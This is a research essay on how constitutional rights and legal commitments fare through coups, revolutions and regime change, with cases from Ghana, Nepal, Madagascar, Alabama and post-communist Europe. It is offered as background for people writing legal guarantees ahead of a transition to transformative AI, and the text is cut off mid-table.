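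A person's job can depend on whether a clause continues an old arrangement or creates a new one. Ghana's constitution of 1969 allowed the government to dismiss people from offices that the preceding military regime had "established", and more than 500 public officers lost their posts. One of them, Sallah, held an office that had existed before the coup of 1966. The attorney general, citing Kelsen's legal theory, argued that the coup had destroyed every public office and the regime had then created them anew. Most of the judges rejected this as far too theoretical a reading of "established", an ordinary English word. They ruled that the office dated from 1961 and that Sallah's dismissal was invalid.

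When there is no usable clause, courts tend to invent a substitute. In Jilani, the judges called the military regime illegal but still upheld closed transactions, routine acts of administration, measures the old constitution would have allowed, and anything that promoted the good of the people. One of the Rhodesian judges who ruled on the white minority government's illegal declaration of independence likewise upheld that government's ordinary measures, to avoid chaos and a legal vacuum.

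New rulers keep ordinary law because nobody can rewrite a whole legal system quickly, and because most of it does not restrict them. Revolutionaries who want to remake society are less willing to keep it. The Bolsheviks at first let judges apply tsarist laws that the revolution had not repealed, then in November 1918 banned them from citing those laws at all. A commitment may therefore be more likely to survive a coup in an ordinary statute than in the constitution. This applies only to commitments that do not restrict the new ruler, and many of those that people most want to preserve are meant to restrict rulers.

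### Nepal and Madagascar in 2025

In 2025 youth-led protests brought down the governments of Nepal and Madagascar within weeks of each other, but only Nepal's constitution stayed in force. Protesters in both countries were angry about corruption and how the political class lived, and neither movement set out to abolish the constitution, according to Abebe and colleagues. The protesters' demands therefore do not explain the difference.

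In Nepal, a ban on 26 social media and messaging platforms on 4 September triggered protests. Security forces shot at demonstrators, and the prime minister resigned within about 30 hours of the height of the protests. A youth organisation, Hami Nepal, then negotiated with the president and the army. More than 10,000 people used the chat platform Discord to debate who should be interim leader, and recommended Sushila Karki, a former chief justice. She took office and promised elections within six months. The army helped with the negotiations but did not take power.

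In Madagascar, where the protests began over power and water cuts, the movement had no leaders who could negotiate for it. CAPSAT, an elite army unit that had helped President Andry Rajoelina take power in 2009, sided with the protesters. Rajoelina fled, calling for respect for the constitution, and CAPSAT's commander, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, announced that the army was in charge. The new regime suspended the 2010 constitution, the Senate, the electoral commission and several courts, but left the lower house of parliament in place.

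Abebe and colleagues attribute much of the contrast to the two armies' histories. Nepal's 2006 peace agreement placed the army under civilian control, and the 2015 constitution added safeguards. Madagascar's army had intervened in political crises in 1972, 1991, 2002 and 2009, and in a 2024 survey 60% of people thought it legitimate for the military to intervene against elected leaders who abuse their power. Two cases cannot prove this explanation, but it fits the wider finding that coups are especially dangerous for constitutions. A constitution can survive a mass movement that brings down the government if the army does not want to govern.

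Nepal held its election on 5 March 2026. The Rastriya Swatantra Party, founded in 2022, won 182 of the 275 seats in the lower house. A constitutional amendment needs a two-thirds majority in both houses, and the party was two seats short of that in the lower house. The new government appointed a task force on amendments that month, but representatives of the protest movement refused to take part because an earlier agreement had promised them a commission that included young people.

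Madagascar's rulers announced a two-year transition that would include a referendum on a new constitution. They named no protesters to their 28-member cabinet. In December 2025 they opened a national consultation, and in April 2026 the authorities arrested several protest leaders who had demonstrated for a clear election timetable.

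## How much of an old constitution reappears in the new one?

A new constitution usually repeats much of the one it replaces, so a right can return after the document that first contained it has lost legal force. Hudson notes in *Copied text in constitutions* that drafters look abroad for guidance but give more weight to their own country's earlier texts. Researchers have measured the overlap in three main ways, which can give very different results for the same pair of documents.

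### Three ways to compare two constitutions

One method is a checklist. Researchers record whether each constitution covers certain topics, such as free speech or a central bank, and compare the answers. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2012), in *Comments on Law and Versteeg's The Declining Influence of the United States*, describe a list of 75 topics and two ways to score it. The simpler score is the share of topics on which the documents agree, because both include the topic or both leave it out. The other is Pearson's phi:

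φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d)]

Here a is the number of topics in both documents, b the number only in the old one, c the number only in the new one, and d the number in neither. Phi is 1 when the documents agree on everything and about 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

Suppose the checklist has ten topics and the old constitution covers five of them.

| New constitution | Topics that agree | Phi |
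|---|---|---|
| Keeps four old topics, drops one, adds one | 80% | 0.6 |
| Keeps all five old topics, adds three | 70% | 0.5 |

The constitution in the bottom row has dropped nothing, but it scores lower because both measures count additions as differences. Elkins and colleagues argue that only dropped topics show that an older model has lost influence.

Another method compares the wording. *Sticky Legacies* (Miller, Aroca and colleagues, 2016) counts the fewest words that must be inserted, deleted or substituted to turn an old section into a new one, divides that count by the length of the longer section, and subtracts the result from 1 to get a similarity score. If "Citizens may criticise public officials" becomes "Citizens may praise public officials", one word in five has changed, so the score is 0.8 even though the right has gone. If it becomes "Peaceful dissent shall never bring punishment",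 the score is 0 because the two versions share no words, yet the new one still protects criticism. A person filling in a checklist would probably judge both cases correctly.

The remaining method compares subject matter statistically. In *The Cultural Evolution of National Constitutions*, Rockmore, Fang and colleagues (2017) used a computer to find 100 topics in 591 constitutions, each a set of words that tend to occur together. They then measured the share of each constitution that falls under each topic. The distance between two constitutions is the sum, over all topics, of P × log(P/Q), where P is the topic's share of the new text and Q its share of the old one. If an old constitution is 60% about rights and 40% about the legislature, a new one split evenly between them is at a distance of 0.02, and one that is 10% about rights and 90% about the legislature is at 0.55. The method ignores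 word order, so it can track broad themes, but changing "criticise" to "praise" would barely affect the result.

### What changes when a country replaces its constitution

In a 2007 paper, Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 92 attributes. The correlation was 0.53 between a new constitution and the one it replaced, and 0.98 between a constitution before and after a year of amendments. If every attribute were a feature that a constitution either has or lacks, and each constitution had half of them, a replacement would change about 22 of the 92 and a year of amendments about one.

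Some of this agreement would exist without any copying, because constitutions from the same period resemble each other anyway. Elkins and colleagues report that the number of years between two constitutions is the most consistently strong predictor of how similar they are. Most replacements come within a couple of decades of the previous constitution, so they would probably score fairly high even if the drafters had never looked at the old text.

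Constitutional changes also vary widely in size. Law and Whalen (2020), in *Constitutional Amendment Versus Constitutional Replacement*, studied more than 1,000 changes over fifteen years using latent semantic analysis, which compares texts by their patterns of word use. Replacements changed a larger share of the text on average, but many were inconsequential, and a few amendments were so large that they amounted to replacements. Most changes of either kind were fairly minor. This finding and the 0.53 could both be right, since Law and Whalen measured text rather than coded attributes and covered a much shorter period.

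The result also depends on which version of the old constitution is used for comparison. Whalen's *Constitutional Amendment Versus Constitutional Change* (2018), an earlier summary of the project, describes comparing each new constitution with the old one as amended. That is the right baseline for measuring what one replacement changed, but it leaves out everything that earlier amendments had already removed. Law and Whalen also find that changes tend to be bigger after longer intervals, so a constitution left unchanged for decades may be rewritten unusually thoroughly.

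Eubank (2019), in *The Evolution of National Constitutions*, attributes over a third of all variation in constitution writing to changes within countries, and concludes that the typical constitution is hardly fixed. But if the rest lies between countries, one could also stress that most differences between constitutions are lasting national ones. Eubank also finds that forms of government converged during the twentieth century towards dispersed power and long lists of specific positive rights (rights to receive something, such as schooling). Some of the change within countries therefore brought constitutions closer to a common model.

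### Are revolutionary constitutions different?

Revolutions seem to affect the design of new constitutions less than one might expect. Researchers have used statistical matching to compare 36 constitutions written after revolutions with 162 adopted without one. The revolutionary constitutions were somewhat easier to amend, and democracy more often followed them, but otherwise they looked much the same. The comparisons of design used only about 16 to 21 of the revolutions, so they could easily have missed moderate differences.

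This is weaker evidence of continuity than it may appear, because both groups consist of new constitutions. The finding is that revolutionaries changed features such as length about as much as other drafters did. Both sets of drafters may have kept most of the old text, or both may have discarded it. Two constitutions can also have the same length and the same number of rights without sharing a single right. The finding does count against the idea that revolutionaries generally invent a new kind of constitution.

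### American constitutions from 1776 to 1907

Miller and colleagues followed individual sections over more than a century. They collected 80 constitutions and 614 amendments from 32 US states and the federal government, and examined six states and the federal constitution in detail. They matched sections across documents by comparing each old section with every new section on the same topic, choosing the closest, and checking the matches by eye.

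| Constitution | Adopted | What remained of it in 1907 |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | 1889 | Every section, unchanged |
| United States | 1787 | 99% of sections, with three modified |
| Minnesota | 1857 | 96% of sections |
| Colorado | 1876 | Nearly all sections |
| Alabama | 1819 | 47% of sections |
| Illinois | 1818 | Very few sections unchanged |
| New Jersey | 1776 | No section unchanged |

The four constitutions at the top were never replaced in this period, and Wyoming's and Colorado's were also young. Alabama, Illinois and New Jersey all adopted new constitutions. Alabama's 47% means that 55 of the 117 sections in its first constitution had a recognisable descendant in 1907, but only 14 of those had kept their wording. By then the state's constitution had 282 sections, so four fifths of it was new.

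Alabama adopted six constitutions between 1819 and 1901, and the 1861 secession constitution changed the least, even though secession was the most dramatic break. Its median section was identical to the previous version. Most seceding states just replaced "United States" with "Confederate States" and strengthened the protection of slavery. The constitutions Alabama adopted after the Confederacy's defeat, in 1865 and 1868, had median similarities below 0.5. The 1875 constitution, which white Southerners wrote after regaining control of the state, had a median similarity of zero.

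The contrast makes sense if a constitution's text depends mainly on who holds power inside the state. Secession left the same planters in charge, while defeat and Reconstruction changed who could vote and govern. But the 1901 constitution also scored below 0.5, even though the same party had governed since the 1870s. A secure ruling group may therefore still rewrite much of the text.

### Reading a new constitution through an old one

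A constitution that has lost its legal force can still affect how judges read its successor. Mazzone and Tecimer's 2022 law review article *Interconstitutionalism* documents this practice in American and foreign courts. Judges often give a reused clause the meaning it had when it first appeared, even if people understood the words differently by the time the new constitution repeated them. They may treat the new constitution as approving court rulings made under the old one. They may also accept powers the government used to exercise, unless the new text rejects them.

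Judges can draw conclusions from what drafters left out as well as from what they kept. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the US Supreme Court considered whether Congress could create a national bank, which the Constitution does not mention. The Articles of Confederation had reserved to the states every power not "expressly" delegated to Congress. The Tenth Amendment omits that word from a similar clause, and the court took the omission as a sign that Congress had implied powers too.

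In *Texas v. White* (1869), the Supreme Court used the Articles of Confederation, which the Constitution had replaced eighty years earlier, to rule that Texas had never legally left the union. The Articles had called the union perpetual, and the Constitution's preamble promised "a more perfect Union", so the court reasoned that the union was still perpetual. President Lincoln had made much the same argument in his inaugural address of 1861, but it did not stop the Civil War, and it became enforceable law in the South only because the Union won.

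Mazzone and Tecimer conclude that even drafters who want to break completely with the old constitution find it hard to do so. This could help a right survive, since reusing its wording may bring back decades of court decisions about what it requires. But those decisions could just as easily have interpreted the right narrowly or with hostility. A new ruler can also replace the judges and get a different interpretation of the same words.

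### Influence after death

A constitution can also influence drafters long after it has failed at home. *The Genesis of Constitutions* (Ramdas, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses language-processing software to trace the influence of 16 well-known constitutions on 572 later ones between 1900 and 2020. The influence of the oldest fell until the Second World War but roughly levelled off after the 1950s. The most durable influences included the American constitution of 1789, the Spanish one of 1812 and the French one of 1848. The king abolished the Spanish constitution after about two years, though it later returned twice, briefly, and the French one lasted about three years.

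This gives some support for writing "seed documents" before the transition, hoping that hurried negotiators will borrow from them. But Ramdas and colleagues chose their 16 constitutions because they were already famous. Rockmore and colleagues, who studied nearly all the constitutions they could assemble, find that a small number have many descendants and most have few. A typical constitution in their network draws on about nine earlier ones, so even a successful seed document would probably supply only part of a new constitution. Their method detects similar themes appearing in a plausible chronological order, which cannot prove copying.

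### Do copied words carry any force?

Similar wording is a poor guide to similar content. *Inferring Mechanisms for Global Constitutional Progress* (Rutherford, Lupu and colleagues, 2016) compared the constitutions of 194 countries. When grouped by wording, the texts largely followed colonial history, with former French, British and Spanish colonies each grouped around the old imperial power. For each country, the researchers then ranked all the other constitutions by their similarity to its own, once by wording and once by 234 coded provisions. The average correlation between the two rankings was only 0.227, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The study also found that different constitutions tend to word the same provision differently. These comparisons are between countries, and wording may be a better guide to content when comparing one country's old and new constitutions, whose drafters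 share a language and a legal tradition.

A provision that reappears in a new constitution may not have come from the old one. Law and Versteeg (2012) find a growing set of rights that appears in nearly all constitutions. They looked for signs that countries were copying Canada, Germany, South Africa or India, and found them only for Canada, mainly among countries that share its common-law tradition. Drafters may be following an international standard rather than any one country. Elkins and colleagues add that almost every right has become steadily more common over time, the exception being the right to bear arms. Rights presumably spread because few politicians want to argue against one in a constitutional assembly.

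Testing whether the old text matters would require comparing countries whose previous constitution had a provision with countries whose previous constitution did not. In a hypothetical example, free speech appears in 95% of new constitutions when the previous one protected it and in 90% when it did not. Free speech almost always seems to survive, but the old text adds only five percentage points. If an unusual clause appears in 60% of new constitutions when the previous one had it and in 2% when it did not, the old text adds 58 points. Someone who wants a right to reappear after the transition might therefore achieve more by making it standard in constitutions everywhere than by entrenching it in one country.

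Even a provision that drafters took from the old constitution needs courts and officials to apply it. The US Constitution of 1787 required states to return people who had escaped from slavery. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865 but did not delete that clause, so Miller and colleagues seem to count it among the 99% of sections that survived.

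## What happens to entrenched rights when a regime falls?

Most rights eventually return to a country's constitution, but people who lose property or the vote in an upheaval often die before they get it back. When rulers ignore the amendment procedure, a right's survival depends less on entrenchment than on whether someone outside the government has the means and motive to insist on it.

### Which rights do later constitutions keep?

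Constitutions have been accumulating rights for two centuries. In *How many rights is enough?*, Elkins and Ginsburg (2021) find that the median constitution had slightly under 20 of the 116 rights on their list in 1900 and has over 40 now. Bolivia's has 88 and Brunei's has two. Elkins, Ginsburg and Simmons (2013), in *Getting to Rights*, call this growth a one-way ratchet. They compared 74 rights across three periods, and the table shows, for some of those rights, the share of each period's new constitutions that included them.

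| Right | 1789–1914 | 1915–1948 | 1949–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom of expression | 69% | 84% | 87% |
| Owning property | 49% | 67% | 75% |
| Presumption of innocence | 6% | 9% | 60% |
| Petitioning the government | 74% | 73% | 47% |
| Citizenship by birth in the country | 59% | 44% | 31% |
| Ban on censorship | 48% | 38% | 24% |
| Jury trial | 37% | 22% | 14% |
| Bearing arms | 8% | 4% | 1% |

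The ratchet is less reliable than its name suggests. The 2013 paper lists four rights that stagnated or declined after early popularity: bearing arms, jury trial, citizenship by birth and intellectual property. But by its figures, twelve rights are rarer in constitutions written since 1949 than in those written before 1915.

These figures also mix old countries with new ones. Jury trial may have become rarer because newly independent states never adopted it, even if no country ever dropped it. The rise in property rights would likewise hide any country that removed them from its constitution. Elkins and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern may not hold within countries.

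Their best evidence on individual countries comes from measuring what percentage of 52 rights in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, each constitution contained. If a country's 1965 constitution had ten percentage points more of these rights than another country's, its later constitutions had about five points more. In a regression that allows for the period, ratification of the treaty and lasting differences between countries, a ten-point difference in the previous constitution predicts a difference of only half a point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Rights therefore persist within countries, but probably more because of a country's legal habits than because drafters feel bound by the previous constitution.

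International lists seem to have had more influence. The nine constitutions written in 1947 contained an average of 17.6 rights. The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, and the six constitutions written in 1949 contained an average of 31. Being included in the declaration made a right about 50% more common in later constitutions, after allowing for how old and how common it already was. The rights in the declaration were spreading faster than others even before 1948, so some of this increase may have happened anyway. Ratifying the 1966 treaty is associated with a further increase of eight percentage points in the share of its rights that a country's next constitution includes.

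New regimes sometimes retain rights promised by a regime they despise. *Fundamental Constitutional Rights in the New Constitutions* examines how much of the communist legacy the new constitutions of east-central Europe would absorb. Several kept much of it, at least in wording. The constitutions of Romania (1991), Slovakia (1992) and Ukraine (1996) each list more than 50 rights, including the healthcare and schooling that communist constitutions had promised.

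A right can also disappear for generations. The French Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789 was part of the constitutions of 1791 and 1793, as *Revolutions and Constitutions* recounts, but most French constitutions of the nineteenth century left it out. The preambles to the 1946 and 1958 constitutions reaffirmed it, but France's Constitutional Council did not begin to treat the preamble as binding law until 1971.

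### Can a constitution forbid its own amendment?

Unamendable clauses are the strongest entrenchment a constitution can offer. The constitutional scholar Yaniv Roznai found them in 212 of 742 constitutions. They appear in 17% of those adopted before 1945, 27% of those from 1945 to 1988, and 54% of those from 1989 to 2013. Many protect the form of government, for example by requiring that the country remain a republic. Drafters often turn to them after a war or a dictatorship. *Eternity clauses in post-conflict and post-authoritarian constitution-making* (Suteu, 2017) examines their use in these settings.

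Article 79(3) of Germany's 1949 Basic Law is the usual model of an entrenched clause. The drafters had seen Hitler's government use the Weimar constitution's own amendment procedure, so they prohibited any amendment that affects the division of the country into states, the states' part in legislation, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 protects human dignity and commits the country to human rights, and Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state bound by law.

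If parliament passes an amendment that may breach these limits, someone with standing can challenge it in the Federal Constitutional Court, which can declare it void if it violates the protected principles. The court has interpreted the limits narrowly. It upheld restrictions on the secrecy of communications in 1970 and on the right to asylum in 1996, and it has never struck down an amendment under Article 79(3). Most specific rights in the Basic Law are unamendable only so far as dignity or another protected principle requires them.

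Other courts have gone further. In 2008 Turkey's Constitutional Court struck down amendments that would have allowed headscarves in universities, ruling that they violated the unamendable principle of secularism. India's Supreme Court ruled in 1973 that parliament could not alter the constitution's "basic structure", although the text contains no such limit. But courts can also use their power of interpretation against an unamendable clause. Honduras limited presidents to one term and made the limit unamendable. In 2015 its Supreme Court declared the limit inapplicable, and President Juan Orlando Hernández won a second term two years later.

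Replacing the whole constitution avoids an unamendable clause. Legally, the clause limits the power to amend, which the constitution created, while those who write a new constitution claim to act for the people, who created the old one. Under Article 146, Germany's Basic Law will lapse when the German people freely adopt another constitution. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court left open whether Article 79(3), the Basic Law's unamendable clause, would bind them in doing so.

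Niger's president, Mamadou Tandja, took this route in 2009. The 1999 constitution limited him to two terms and prohibited any change to the limit, so he proposed a new constitution. The Constitutional Court ruled against the plan, and Tandja then dissolved the court. In August, the government declared that voters had approved the new text. Soldiers overthrew him six months later, and another constitution restored the limit in 2010. The clause didn't stop Tandja, but he had to break the law openly to get around it, which probably lost him some support.

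These cases suggest that an unamendable clause works best against gradual legal erosion, when the court is independent and the ruler still cares about appearing lawful. Such a clause can also protect commitments that later generations come to regard as mistakes. Portugal's 1976 constitution declared the nationalisations that followed its revolution irreversible, and its list of unamendable principles included collective ownership of the main means of production. In 1989 parliament amended the constitution, including the list, to allow privatisation.

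### Who gets confiscated property back?

Property is a hard test of whether entrenched rights survive, because revolutionaries often want to take it and the new owners soon have reasons to keep it. Russia's Fundamental Laws of 1906 declared property inviolable and required fair compensation for compulsory purchase. The Bolsheviks abolished the landlords' ownership without compensation in their Decree on Land, the day after they seized power in 1917. They repudiated the state's debts in February 1918 and nationalised large industry that June.

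Cuba's constitution of 1940 protected property more strongly. It banned confiscation and allowed expropriation only for a public purpose, with cash compensation set by a court and paid beforehand. Fidel Castro had promised to restore that constitution, and his government's Fundamental Law of February 1959 repeated much of it, including the general rule on property, with an exception for the fallen dictator and his associates. But the cabinet could amend the Fundamental Law by itself. In May 1959 the government offered landowners twenty-year bonds instead of cash, and in 1960 it nationalised American companies and then most large Cuban ones. The right remained in the text for several months after the revolution, but it stopped protecting owners as soon as the government wanted their property.

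Foreign owners did better than citizens, because their governments could bargain for them. Russia agreed in the 1990s to pay France $400 million for old bonds and other claims, a small fraction of what the French holders wanted. Cuba settled with Canada, France and Spain, among others. The United States certified 5,913 claims against Cuba, worth about $1.9 billion, but they were still unpaid half a century later.

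Central European governments returned far more after 1989, but they did it under new laws. Each country decided which losses to recognise.

| Country | Main law | Who got what |
|---|---|---|
| Czechoslovakia | Extrajudicial Rehabilitation Act, 1991 | Resident citizens could reclaim property taken after 25 February 1948 |
| East Germany | Property Act, 1990 | Owners generally got property back, except what the Soviet occupation had taken in 1945–49 |
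| Hungary | Compensation Act, 1991 | Owners got vouchers, with lower rates for larger losses and a cap of 5 million forints |
| Poland | No general law | A 2005 act paid 20% of the value of property left in lands that became Soviet |

The cut-off dates were political decisions. Czechoslovakia's excluded the ethnic Germans whom it had expelled and dispossessed in 1945 and 1946. The residence requirement shut out most people who had fled communism, until the Czech Constitutional Court removed it in 1994. (The citizenship requirement remained.)

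Germany amended the Basic Law to exclude the return of estates that the Soviet authorities had taken without compensation. Former landowners argued that the amendment violated Article 79(3), which makes certain constitutional principles unamendable, but the Federal Constitutional Court rejected the argument in 1991.

Russia never passed a general restitution law. Its 1991 law on the victims of political repression allowed some claims, but not for property taken under the nationalisation laws. Another law that year let tenants take ownership of their state flats. One obvious reason for the difference is that some Czech and Hungarian owners were still alive after forty years, while almost nobody who had owned a Russian estate in 1917 was alive in 1991. Estonia and Latvia support this explanation, since the Soviet Union annexed them only in 1940 and both returned land and buildings after independence.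 However, both also regarded Soviet rule as an illegal occupation, which gave their governments another reason to return property.

Three quarters of the constitutions written since 1949 include a right to own property, but that figure is little guide to whose property is safe, or from whom. A checklist could easily record the same right in the Soviet constitution of 1936, which protected citizens' personal property, meaning their savings, houses and household goods. Existing titles are similarly weak evidence that human property would be safe after the transition to transformative AI.

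### Which rights change what governments do?

The effect of a constitutional right is hard to measure because countries choose their own constitutions. If a country that already tolerates trade unions adds a right to unionise, its unions will look well protected whether or not the right made any difference.

*Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (Chilton and Versteeg, 2016) examines six political rights with a method designed to reduce this bias. It distinguishes individual rights, such as free expression and free movement, from organisational rights, which people exercise through a body such as a union or a political party. Countries respected organisational rights more after adopting them, but adopting individual rights made little or no measurable difference.

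Chilton and Versteeg's later book, *How constitutional rights matter* (2020), confirmed the pattern and counted freedom of religion as an organisational right, since people usually practise it through churches and similar bodies. The book combined global statistics with survey experiments in Turkey and the United States and case studies of Colombia, Myanmar, Poland, Russia and Tunisia. On the blog Summary, Judgment, they explain that they ran ten regression models for each right. One model includes fixed effects for countries and years, so it compares each country with its own past and removes worldwide trends. In that model, the constitutional right to unionise is still associated with better protection of workers' rights.

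The explanation is that organizations have more means and more reason to fight a violation than individuals do. A person silenced by the police has to bear the whole burden of a lawsuit or protest, while everyone shares the benefit. A union already has members, money and staff, and it will cease to exist if it does nothing. Chilton and Versteeg argue on Summary, Judgment that such groups can use a right even under an autocrat and without independent courts, because many autocrats want to appear to follow the constitution. In *Organizational Rights in Times of Crisis*, a review of the book, Linos welcomes this as a source of resistance to populist and authoritarian governments.

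But organisations may cause both the constitutional right and the respect for it in practice. Strong unions can get a clause into the constitution and would probably defend themselves well without it. In Poland the government registered the trade union Solidarity in 1980, imposed martial law in 1981 and banned the union in 1982. Solidarity survived underground and negotiated its legal return in 1989. Its members' persistence presumably mattered far more than any clause in a communist constitution. Organisations are also an obvious target for a hostile state. Russia's Supreme Court banned the Jehovah's Witnesses in 2017, although the constitution guarantees religious freedom.

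Adding more rights may even weaken their protection. In a survey experiment during a constitutional referendum in Chile, Chilton and Versteeg (2025) found that people think extra rights have no downside. They argue that a long list lets governments excuse violating the rights they dislike by claiming to serve other rights. Their evidence also includes data from many countries between 1946 and 2018 and the adoption of Russia's 1993 constitution. If their argument is correct, the growing number of rights over two centuries is a poor measure of progress.

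The Comparative Constitutional Compliance Database, which Jerg Gutmann and colleagues built, compares what constitutions require with what governments do in four areas: property and the rule of law, political rights, civil rights, and basic human rights. It covers 175 countries since 1900, according to Metelska-Szaniawska, Lewczuk and Mętrak in *Economic consequences of respecting and violating constitutions revisited using a new set*. Gutmann and colleagues found that compliance rose over the long run, mostly around 1990, and that democracies comply more than dictatorships, with military regimes complying least.

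The jump in compliance around 1990 fits the view that a change of regime can put neglected rights into effect as well as destroy working ones. But many countries also rewrote their constitutions then, so better compliance may come partly from new texts. A country can also comply with its constitution without being free. Brunei's constitution, for example, grants few rights that its government could violate. North Korea's, by contrast, guarantees freedom of religion, yet the government imprisons pastors, as Elkins and Ginsburg note.

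Specialists seem to consider the structure of government more important than lists of rights. In *Which Constitutional Provisions Are Most Important?*, Albert, Barak-Corren and ten colleagues (2024) each rated 340 types of provision by how much they matter to the way a country is governed. The amendment procedure, the secret ballot, electoral commissions and the structure of the executive rated highest, and almost none of the top provisions were rights. They stress that the ratings are intuitions, and several of the twelve specialize in constitutional structure, which may have influenced their answers. Still, the ratings are consistent with the cases above, in which the right to property depended on who controlled the amendment procedure.

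### Black voting in the American South

The Fifteenth Amendment probably shows the longest well-documented gap between a right's legal force and its effect. After the American Civil War, Congress required the defeated states to let Black men vote. The Fourteenth Amendment (1868) guaranteed equal protection of the laws and made a state liable to lose seats in Congress if it denied men the vote. The Fifteenth (1870) banned racial discrimination in voting. Hundreds of thousands of Black men registered and helped elect the Reconstruction governments of the South.

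Elections, fraud and organised violence brought down those governments in the 1870s, and the last federal troops guarding them stood down in 1877. The new rulers could not repeal the amendments, so they wrote rules that avoided mentioning race. Louisiana's constitution of 1898 required voters to pass a literacy test or own property, but exempted men who could vote on 1 January 1867, and their sons and grandsons. No Black man in Louisiana could vote on that date. The state had 130,334 registered Black voters in 1896, 5,320 in 1900 and 1,342 in 1904.

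The Supreme Court did little to stop this. It upheld Mississippi's literacy test and poll tax in 1898. In 1903 Jackson Giles, a Black man from Montgomery, asked it to order Alabama to register him and thousands of others. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes replied that if the whole system was a fraud, the court could not cure it by adding names to the roll, and that a wrong on this scale needed a political remedy. Congress could have provided one, but it never applied the Fourteenth Amendment's penalty.

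The amendments slowly regained some effect in court. The Supreme Court struck down Oklahoma's grandfather clause in 1915 and party primaries reserved for white voters in 1944. After decades of litigation and protest, Congress passed the Voting Rights Act of 1965, using its power to enforce the Fifteenth Amendment. The act suspended literacy tests in much of the South, sent federal officials to register voters, and required certain states to get federal approval before changing their election rules. The US Commission on Civil Rights reported that registration among Black adults rose from 7% before the act to 60% in 1967 in Mississippi, and from 32% to 59% in Louisiana.

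The Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, fared much better. Graber (2021), in *The Post–Civil War Amendments as a Constitutional Revolution?*, argues that the war changed what the two sides were fighting about, and that by 1876 white supremacists were contesting racial equality rather than slavery itself. On this view, a right becomes secure when its strongest opponents give up on reversing it, which never happened with the Fifteenth Amendment in the South.

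### What is a dormant right worth?

The Fifteenth Amendment did very little for most of the people it was meant to protect. A Black man who turned 21 in Louisiana in 1898 would have been 88 when the Voting Rights Act passed. Nobody compensated him for the elections he missed, or for the schools and roads that officials could safely deny to people without votes. The amendment may even have done some harm by letting the rest of the country believe the law had settled the matter.

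The surviving text did help the people who came later. Because the amendment was already in force, Congress needed only a statute in 1965, and the Supreme Court upheld it the following year as an exercise of the power the amendment gave Congress. A new amendment would have needed ratification by 38 of the 50 states, so the eleven former Confederate states could have blocked it with only two others.

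How much the old text contributed is still debated. The final votes on the act, 328 to 74 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate, were well above the two thirds needed to propose an amendment, and the states had ratified one in 1964 that banned poll taxes in federal elections. *For the Symposium on Bruce Ackerman, We The People, Volume Three* (2014) discusses a dispute over whether the civil rights era was a conscious act of lawmaking by the people. If it was, the movement of the 1960s deserves most of the credit, and it might have won equal voting rights without the Fifteenth Amendment, though probably later. Beaumont (2026), in *The Unbound Constitution Reconsidered*, describes even the eventual result as only a partly successful adaptation of the Constitution.

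The revival also depended on conditions that a more complete change of power would have removed. The United States and its Supreme Court remained in place. Black citizens who moved north could vote there, and politicians competed for their support. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, founded in 1909, had lawyers who could bring case after case. Alabama's officials understood how much these lawsuits mattered and kept the association from operating in the state between 1956 and 1964.

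Soviet dissidents tried to use a dormant constitution without these advantages. On 5 December 1965, Soviet Constitution Day, a small group in Moscow's Pushkin Square demanded an open trial for two arrested writers. The constitution promised public trials, and the protesters carried a banner calling on the government to respect it. The police broke up the gathering within minutes, and a court sent both writers to labour camps the following February. The protest helped start a human rights movement, but it had no independent court to appeal to and no voters whom the government needed. A right that goes dormant during the transition could return as Black voting rights did only if some of the people who want it back still have power of their own.

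## Can those who are losing power protect themselves by law?

Departing rulers can often protect themselves by law for a while, but mainly when they or their allies keep some power. A dictator who agrees to elections is in a similar position to people who write legal guarantees before the transition to transformative AI. Both still have a say over the rules, expect to lose it, and need their successors to honour the bargain. The main difference is that a retiring general usually leaves a friendly army behind him, while people who lose power to AI systems, or to whoever controls those systems, may have nothing comparable.

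### How many democracies inherit a dictator's constitution?

Albertus and Menaldo, in *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*, count 122 transitions to democracy between 1800 and 2006. In 80 of them (66%), the new democracy began under a constitution that a dictatorship had adopted. Elected governments later scrapped 26 of those constitutions, and only 12 had major amendments that reduced the old elite's advantages.

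This can be true even though 66% of transitions in the earlier count came with a new constitution. A dictatorship may adopt a constitution shortly before it hands over power, which makes the text both new and inherited.

The 66% counts any constitution adopted under a dictatorship, whatever the reason for adopting it. It includes Mexico's transition in 2000, although Mexico's constitution dates from 1917, and South Korea's in 1988, although the government had negotiated the 1987 constitution with the opposition after mass protests. On the other hand, Albertus and Menaldo class Portugal's 1976 constitution as democratic, even though it gave a military council the power to review laws. Outgoing rulers probably wrote themselves guarantees deliberately in well under two thirds of democracies.

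### What do departing rulers put in the rules?

| Device | Example |
|---|---|
| Reserved seats | Myanmar's army fills a quarter of the seats in parliament |
| Veto thresholds | Chile required three fifths or two thirds of both chambers to amend its constitution |
| Appointed judges | A military-dominated council chose two of the seven judges on Chile's constitutional court |
| Amnesty | Turkey's 1982 constitution barred legal claims over the ruling generals' decisions |
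| Electoral rules | Brazil's generals split a conservative state in two to give the region more seats |
| Control of the army's budget | Chile's armed forces automatically received 10% of copper revenues |

These devices work best together. Reserved seats and skewed electoral rules give the old elite a large minority in parliament, and a high amendment threshold lets that minority block constitutional changes, including changes to the seats, the electoral rules and the amnesty.

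Albertus and Menaldo also count federalism, second chambers, proportional representation, property rights and bans on retroactive punishment as signs of elite bias. This list seems too broad, since many constitutions that no dictator influenced contain these features. Albertus and Menaldo themselves describe a ban on retroactive punishment in Ecuador's 1984 constitution as a change in the people's favour.

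Turkey's amnesty lasted until voters abolished it in 2010. Four years later a court sentenced Kenan Evren, the 96-year-old who had led the 1980 coup, to life in prison. He died before the courts decided his appeal.

### Did the dictators and their allies do better?

In *Dealing with Dictators* (2014), Albertus and Menaldo compared what happened to the last dictator before each of 113 transitions between 1875 and 2004. They counted a dictator as punished if he suffered exile, prison or death within a year of leaving office.

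| Did the democracy inherit a dictatorship's constitution? | Transitions | Last dictator punished |
|---|---|---|
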